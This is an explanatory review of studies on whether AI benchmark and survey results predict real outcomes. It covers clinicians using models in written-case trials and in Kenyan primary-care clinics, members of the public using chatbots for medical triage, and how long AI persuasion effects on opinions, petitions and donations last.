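Doctors might, for instance, use a chatbot as a search engine, asking about one symptom or drug without describing the patient. The gains from pasting in whole cases fit this explanation. But better questions would not have been enough in Wu and colleagues' trial. Conversations were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and physicians who sent more messages did no better. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both what they wrote and what GPT-5.4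 had produced for them.

In the dermatology study, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and in 61 of these (36%) the physician did not adopt the correct answer. In another 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. The two error rates are almost equal, but physicians lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice, because CORA was usually right when they disagreed. With a less accurate model, bad advice would account for a larger share of the lost answers. A count of correct answers also leaves out how harmful each mistake is, so the rare bad advice could matter more if following it were fatal.

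Physicians were more likely to follow CORA when they thought its citations supported its answer. When CORA was right, they adopted its advice 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they thought none did. The citations may not have caused these differences, because the physicians judged the support themselves, and a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously.

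Experiments that control the AI's advice give stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent the drop. Training may not fully solve the problem either. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* that looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, among physicians trained in AI.

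### Better than the doctor, or better than both?

"AI helps doctors" can mean that doctors do better with a model than without it, or that the two together do better than either alone. The dermatologists did better with CORA (82.6%) than without it (70.8%), but CORA alone did better still (87.5%). The first meaning is the relevant one for a hospital that will always have a doctor in charge. The second matters for the claim that human oversight makes a model's decisions more accurate.

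*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether combinations generally meet the second standard. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to the summary in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the combinations did not outperform the better partner on average. Novices in the biology trial who scored below the best standalone models fit this pattern. Few of the experiments can have involved a model as strong as GPT-4, because it came out in March 2023.

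The dermatology counts show why the second standard is so demanding. In 219 decisions, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 171 of these, or 78%. To beat CORA, the physicians had to pick the right side more than 78% of the time, and they did so 64% of the time. This threshold rises as models improve, so a better model can make doctors more accurate and still leave them further behind the model.

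Doctors who always knew when to trust CORA would have reached 94%, well above CORA's own score. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* reanalysed the experiments in the meta-analysis and found some evidence that people learn this if they are told afterwards whether they were right. In experiments that gave both this feedback and AI explanations, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The experiments also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for new ones that vary feedback directly. Feedback is easy to give in an experiment, but a doctor in a clinic may never learn how a patient's illness turned out.

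### From written cases to patients

All of these trials scored written answers that nobody used to treat patients, so their results are themselves proxies for what happens to patients. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has gone further and tested a model during patient care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge but can overrule for a serious one.

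*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Roughly 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% of visits without it.

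As in the trials with written cases, access to the tool alone made little difference. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who never saw the alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not significant. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the larger reductions in errors come from this later period.

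It is less clear whether patients benefited. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not significant, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. The reviewers judged records, not the care itself, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without changing treatment. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking and examination, where fuller notes would improve the ratings most. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

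Korom and colleagues tried an even cheaper measure, using AI models as reviewers. Treatment errors fell by 22% by GPT-4.1's review and 19% by o3's, compared with 13% by the physicians'. The models may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had influenced. But the physicians' figure could be too low, because they often disagreed about what counted as an error, and random disagreement makes a real effect look smaller.

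### The randomized follow-up

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began in the same network four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The primary endpoint, treatment failure as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

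The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI, although the raw rates slightly favour the control group. The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and clinician, and the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. If treatment was more likely to fail there for other reasons, the raw comparison would be biased against AI. The change in direction after adjustment is still a reason for caution. Agweyu and colleagues put the effect at between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

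Experts rated the quality of care from 2,000 records, and it was better with AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this improvement in its headline and the lack of an effect on patients in the text below. But the researchers found no clear difference in specific treatments, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics. The numbers were small, but this adds to the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care.

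The trial can't show that better-rated decisions fail to help patients, because too few patients had bad outcomes. If the earlier study's 13% reduction in treatment errors had carried over completely to treatment failures, they would have fallen from 2% to 1.74%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 43,000 patients per group, even ignoring that each clinician saw many patients. This trial had about 4,700. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so an outcome that patients care about can be a very insensitive measure of a clinician's decisions.

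Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and 57% in part. The panel judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow an alert unjustified. Unlike Penda's own study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some control clinicians may also have already learned from the tool, which would make the trial understate its effect. In the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult came to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, and some of them may later have been assigned to the control group.

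## Do members of the public get the medical accuracy that models show on their own?

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge much of what a model tells them, but a member of the public with a stomach ache may not. To measure how much difference this makes, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults and asked them to decide what to do as though they were the patient.

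Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. They got credit for the conditions if at least one matched the key.

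The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no participant involved.

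| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

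On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The paper's abstract describes both results as "no better than the control group". That is accurate for choosing an action but too generous for naming a relevant condition. People without a model did significantly better at that, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the control group's score as 47%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, which fits the odds ratio.

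About 43% of all participants' answers had the right action, compared with 20% for random guessing, and no model's users differed significantly from the control group. The margin of error on each comparison is roughly 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But GPT-4o alone scored about 22 points above the control group, and a prediction that its users would gain that much would have been badly wrong. In the trials with doctors, participants gained between 11% and 83% of the model's lead. In this trial, they gained about none of it when choosing the action, and they did worse than the control group at identifying conditions.

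The gap between 95% and 34% probably overstates the loss, because the scoring favoured thorough answers, as it did in some of the trials with doctors. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model may well list several. The choice of action is a fairer comparison, since everyone had to pick one option. On that measure, the models scored about 13 points higher than their users on average, and the difference for Llama 3 was not significant.

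The trial doesn't show that a chatbot leads to worse decisions about where to seek care than a search engine does. People without a model chose the wrong action about as often as people with one, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Still, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned in the University of Oxford's announcement that asking a model about symptoms can be dangerous, and some of the models' answers were.

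### How a conversation lost the answer

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives two participants' conversations with GPT-4o about this scenario. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room and painkillers. The other described the same symptoms but called it the worst headache ever and said it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room.

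Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of similar messages getting opposite advice. But they point out in their transcript notes that only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset, which is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The first participant had read about it in the scenario and left it out, so the difference in advice is partly due to missing information. The model still did badly with the first participant, whose stiff neck and sensitivity to light were reason enough to consider meningitis, which it gave as a possible cause in the second conversation. It could also have asked the first participant how the headache began.

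Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that users left out some of the necessary information at the start of 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The Star describes about half of the mistakes as apparent user error, but Bean argues that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

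The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users corrected such errors. For example, a participant with the kidney-stone scenario corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion.

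The table allows a rough estimate of where the accuracy was lost. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases alone and in an average of 68.6% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of participants' answers included one:

share that survived the conversation = 68.6 / 94.9 = 0.72

share that survived the user's choice = 34.5 / 68.6 = 0.50

On these figures, users lost more accuracy after the model had named a relevant condition than before. This comparison is approximate because some participants may have thought of the condition themselves, and the models' long lists may inflate the 94.9%.

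Choosing was hard because most of the models' suggestions were wrong. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Advice about what to do can also be confusing. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of advice, describes a vague question about dizziness and a reply that mixes self-care tips, warnings about when to seek urgent care and a request for more information. Each part is medically relevant, but the reader can't easily tell what to do now.

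Participants did not seem to notice the problem. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with hundreds of people are slow, so Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods would have predicted their results. The first was MedQA, a popular benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the score of the people who had used that model.

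The models scored higher than their users in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. More seriously, the exam scores and the users' scores were largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores don't show which scenarios users will struggle with. Noise may explain some of the lack of correlation, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage.

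The second method replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which received a scenario and instructions to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words and keep its messages short. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. This took only 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
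|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy for the conditions, so it was a better guide there than the standalone score. It reproduced none of the drop for the choice of action.

The simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line relating real users' scores to simulated patients' scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real users did too. For the choice of action, the slopes were 0.33 (±0.25) with GPT-4o, 0.31 (±0.31) with Llama 3 and 0.20 (±0.38) with Command R+. For identifying conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no visible relationship.

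The slopes for the action are low partly because the simulated patients' scores were extreme. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the patients were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. A varied group of people rarely scores at either extreme, so the slope would be below 1 even if both methods ranked the scenarios identically. Extreme scores can't explain the near-zero slopes for the conditions, though with only ten scenarios per model, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

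The lack of variation suggests that the simulation failed partly because a single model played every patient. Telling that model it has no medical knowledge also doesn't remove what it has learned about which symptoms matter. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which covers chatbots in general, finds that simulated users are easier to satisfy than real ones, give more positive feedback and cause fewer misunderstandings. Tests that rely on them may therefore overestimate how well a chatbot performs. A user model trained on real people's messages behaved more like real users.

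Developers can still use simulated patients to find faults. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a clear and cooperative patient has a problem worth fixing before the public uses it. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will work well for real users. Before treating the score as a forecast, a developer would have to compare it with real users' results on the same cases, as Bean and colleagues did.

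*SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, takes roughly this limited view. Its developers based their simulated users on real conversations, but they expect conversations with actual users to be longer and more varied, and they consider live monitoring necessary after launch. Another risk is that the model marking the chatbots' replies may have had the same weaknesses as one of the chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the patients and marked the replies, and the chatbot for India was also a Claude model.

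### Invented illnesses and older models

The participants in the Oxford trial weren't ill, and it isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse. Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial of GPT-4 with doctors, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A person in pain can feel where it hurts and has more reason to be careful than a participant paid £2.25. But real patients don't have their symptoms written out in front of them, as the participants did, and they may be frightened by something like a sudden severe headache.

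The choice of illnesses probably made the models look less helpful. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions with easily described symptoms, which people can often look up without help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 77.5% of students' top diagnoses were correct with a model, compared with 32.4% without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, nobody in the control group got the diagnosis right. Medical students also know how to describe a case, so their larger gain could be due to their training, the rarer diseases, or both.

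The models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder reports that the researchers ran them without the background instructions that a finished product gives its model. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since retired the ChatGPT model used in the trial, and that current models answer health questions much better and ask follow-up questions about six times as often. These comparisons come from OpenAI's internal data. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

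### Do chatbots that ask questions close the gap?

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical benchmarks, like the written cases in the trials with doctors, leave out the interview with the patient. A chatbot that interviewed patients itself might recover some of the lost accuracy.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about a user's circumstances. Each of 130 people tried both this version and the ordinary one on their own health questions, in random order. The adapted version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the adapted version and 3.3 with the ordinary one. Participants found the adapted version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but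 they had no clear preference about which to use next time.

In an earlier round, only one of ten participants replied directly to the chatbot's questions, because it buried them in long answers and some people thought they were rhetorical. The final version put its questions in one column and its current best answer in another, so the results reflect the layout as well as the model.

Sayres and colleagues measured participants' satisfaction, and the participants' questions had no answer key. Satisfaction is a doubtful measure of accuracy. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o's users were more willing to recommend such models, even though they did no better than the control group. A model that asks more questions doesn't necessarily give better answers. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which models became less accurate when researchers simply told them to ask clarifying questions.

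Symptom-checking apps, which usually take users through a fixed series of questions, provide some indirect evidence. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that a good app helped people judge more accurately how urgently they needed care, but ChatGPT didn't. People often ignored wrong advice, especially from ChatGPT, so gullibility doesn't seem to be the main problem. The app's structured questions may have helped, but the researchers had also chosen an app that performed well.

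No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with newer models, so it is unknown whether the gap has shrunk. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on what people said about chatbots, along with checks of the chatbots' answers. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and conversations, which would make a repeat easier, but the control group would be harder to reproduce. Few search results came with an AI summary in 2024, so people who used a search engine were mostly working without AI, whereas today many would be using it.

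## Do attitude changes measured in AI persuasion experiments last and change behaviour?

Persuasion research avoids one problem of medical benchmarks because its standard test has a person talk to the model. But the test usually measures the person's opinion minutes after the conversation. Campaigns and charities care what people think weeks later and what they do, so the immediate opinion is a proxy for those outcomes.

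### How a survey experiment works

Researchers recruit paid participants through a site such as Prolific. Each participant reads a statement about, say, rail fares and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group exchange typed messages with a model instructed to argue for the statement, though in some experiments they read a single written message instead. People in the control group usually chat with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the treatment group now averages 60 and the control group averages 50, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

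Random assignment makes this a fair estimate of the conversation's effect on those people that day. But participants follow the conversation closely because they are paid to, and everyone in the treatment group has one, whereas most people would never start one. Nobody argues the other side before the final question. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want.

### Conspiracy theories and elections

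Much of the recent interest began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, so a typical person who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would have ended near 64. The first of the two experiments included follow-ups after ten days and two months, and the effect was still present at two months.

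In 2026, *Science* published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the article's public dataset contained extra rows from a code-merging error and that the analysis had not applied the screening rules consistently with the article. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Their corrected data, from September 2026, cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The errors therefore probably don't change the main finding.

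Later experiments extended this work to other conspiracy theories. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, reduced belief in some very old ones. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a test on 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The test took place soon after each event, when even investigators knew little.

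Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied the method to elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved people in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 US election, Trump supporters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign. The experiments measured what people said about candidates, not how they voted.

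### More facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and shifted attitudes by 9.4 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 10 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them about 7.

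Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The levers experiments were much larger, which makes a 3-point difference easier to detect.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. The average effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and larger models tended to persuade more.

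The same instructions made models less accurate. About 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate. An opinion score doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts a person persuaded by a false claim the same as one persuaded by a true claim.

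False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model can also be both persuasive and accurate. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the original conspiracy experiments as true. The model was arguing against false theories, so it had plenty of true facts to use. On many political questions, a model told to supply ever more facts may run out of good ones.

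### AI against debaters and canvassers

One way to judge whether 10 points is a lot is to have skilled people attempt the same task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, AI and human persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

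The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the best performer won £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

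| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best of 1,154 participants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

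The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The contest therefore depended partly on typing. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in 95 seconds, so the gap might be much smaller in a spoken conversation. But a voice assistant can also talk, and people may absorb less of a long speech than of a long message. The result is good evidence about text chats with strangers, which campaigns use, but weak evidence about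 doorstep conversations or formal spoken debates.

### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the issues again. They did so five to ten months after their conversations, typically ten.

| Conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
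| GPT-4 Turbo on conspiracy theories | About 20% lower belief | Still present | 2 months |
| GPT-4o on political issues | About 10 points | 36–42% of the immediate effect | 1 month |
| AI on UK policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) | 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders on UK policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (95% interval −1.1 to 1.9) | 5 to 10 months |

Treating the immediate effects on political opinions as lasting would overestimate the effects a month later by a factor of about 2.5. For AI, it would overestimate the effects after five to ten months by a factor of nearly seven.

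AI was still ahead of the human persuaders at the follow-up, but its lead among the same people had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). A developer could have used the immediate scores to judge correctly whether AI or a debater has more influence, but not to usefully estimate how much the difference would matter later.

Opinions seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, the share left after five months would be

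0.4^5 = 0.01

or 1%, and after ten months it would be practically zero. But about 14% of the AI's effect remained, with a range of roughly 3% to 26%. The one-month and later figures come from different experiments with different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. It does suggest that researchers shouldn't extrapolate from a single follow-up.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear probably wouldn't have kept doing so for months. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect a real change. It applies less to the 11 points that disappeared, which could include both sincere changes that faded and answers that were never sincere. The follow-up was also not preregistered.

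It is less clear why conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months. The effect may have lasted because the model answered the specific evidence each person had given. A believer who learns that a photograph was faked, for example, has no new reason to trust it a month later. Opinions on taxes or immigration depend more on values, and people often hear new arguments about them. The experiments differed in too many other ways to test this explanation.

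### Signing petitions

Persuasion might change people's opinions without changing their actions, or the reverse. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with eight real UK petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in two studies.

Participants first answered questions about the cause, then chatted with a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to persuade them to sign the petition. Those who said they were willing could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

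The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. In the first study, participants donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to keep their donation with it when they could switch to another charity. They made slightly more clicks in a tedious task that raised money, but that result depended on a single petition.

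Opinions changed much less in the second study. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Nobody seems to have used support to forecast signatures, but a reader who saw only this small change would probably have expected fewer than the nearly 20 extra signatures per 100 people measured straight after the conversation.

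The ranking of methods is where the proxy did badly. The instruction to give information about the issue changed opinions more than most others, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures:

| Strategy in the second study | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
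| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, this correlation across treatments is the one that matters for judging whether changes in attitude predict changes in behaviour.

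The title of that part of the paper calls the effects "uncorrelated", a stronger claim than the data support. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the interval is wider. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, so random error could easily have hidden a real relationship. On this evidence, an opinion score is still a poor basis for choosing a strategy.

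A likely reason for the mismatch is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Supporters have little room to move on an opinion scale, but they may not have signed yet. Campaigners similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters.

### Donating real money

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers could persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the persuasion attempt, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it away.

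People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was just over three times as large, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most of the difference came from donors giving more, though the AI also raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points.

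AI beat the canvassers at changing both opinions and donations, which supports the opinion experiments in one respect. But the researchers had changed the AI's instructions for donations so that it explained what a gift would achieve, which earlier research had found more effective for getting people to act. The result therefore doesn't show that a model optimised for one task would also be best at the other.

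The donations were small and came from money that participants had just received, whereas AppcoUK's 22,583 donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money. The canvassers also typed to strangers instead of speaking to them in person. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and again asked them to donate. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the difference between their effects was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). The first donations may still be useful to a charity, but they don't show that participants had become regular donors.

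### What human campaigns achieve

No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned voters to talk with a current AI model and then checked whether they voted. Such a trial is possible because official US records show who voted, though not for whom, and researchers have already measured how text messages from friends affect turnout. There is also little evidence on other everyday behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI conversations increased purchases, but the petition researchers leave vaccination, news reading and dieting to future work.

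Studies of human campaigns are the best available guide to how survey results compare with real-world effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that this contact has no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. When campaigns contacted voters months before an election, researchers who measured the effect immediately often found persuasion, but it had usually faded by election day.

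In the AI experiments, ordinary participants with no training moved opinions by 4.7 points in a paid text chat, and canvassers moved them by 6.9. Real campaigns change so few votes that this format seems to exaggerate human persuasion, and it probably exaggerates what AI would achieve in an election too. The comparison is rough, because it compares policy opinions in Britain with candidate choice in the United States, where party loyalty leaves little room for persuasion. Lin and colleagues did find shifts in candidate preference, and David Rand, a senior author of that paper and the levers study, told Scientific American that the results contradict the usual view that people's minds are extremely hard to change about politics. The results contradict that view for the minutes after a conversation, but nobody has yet shown that they hold on election day.

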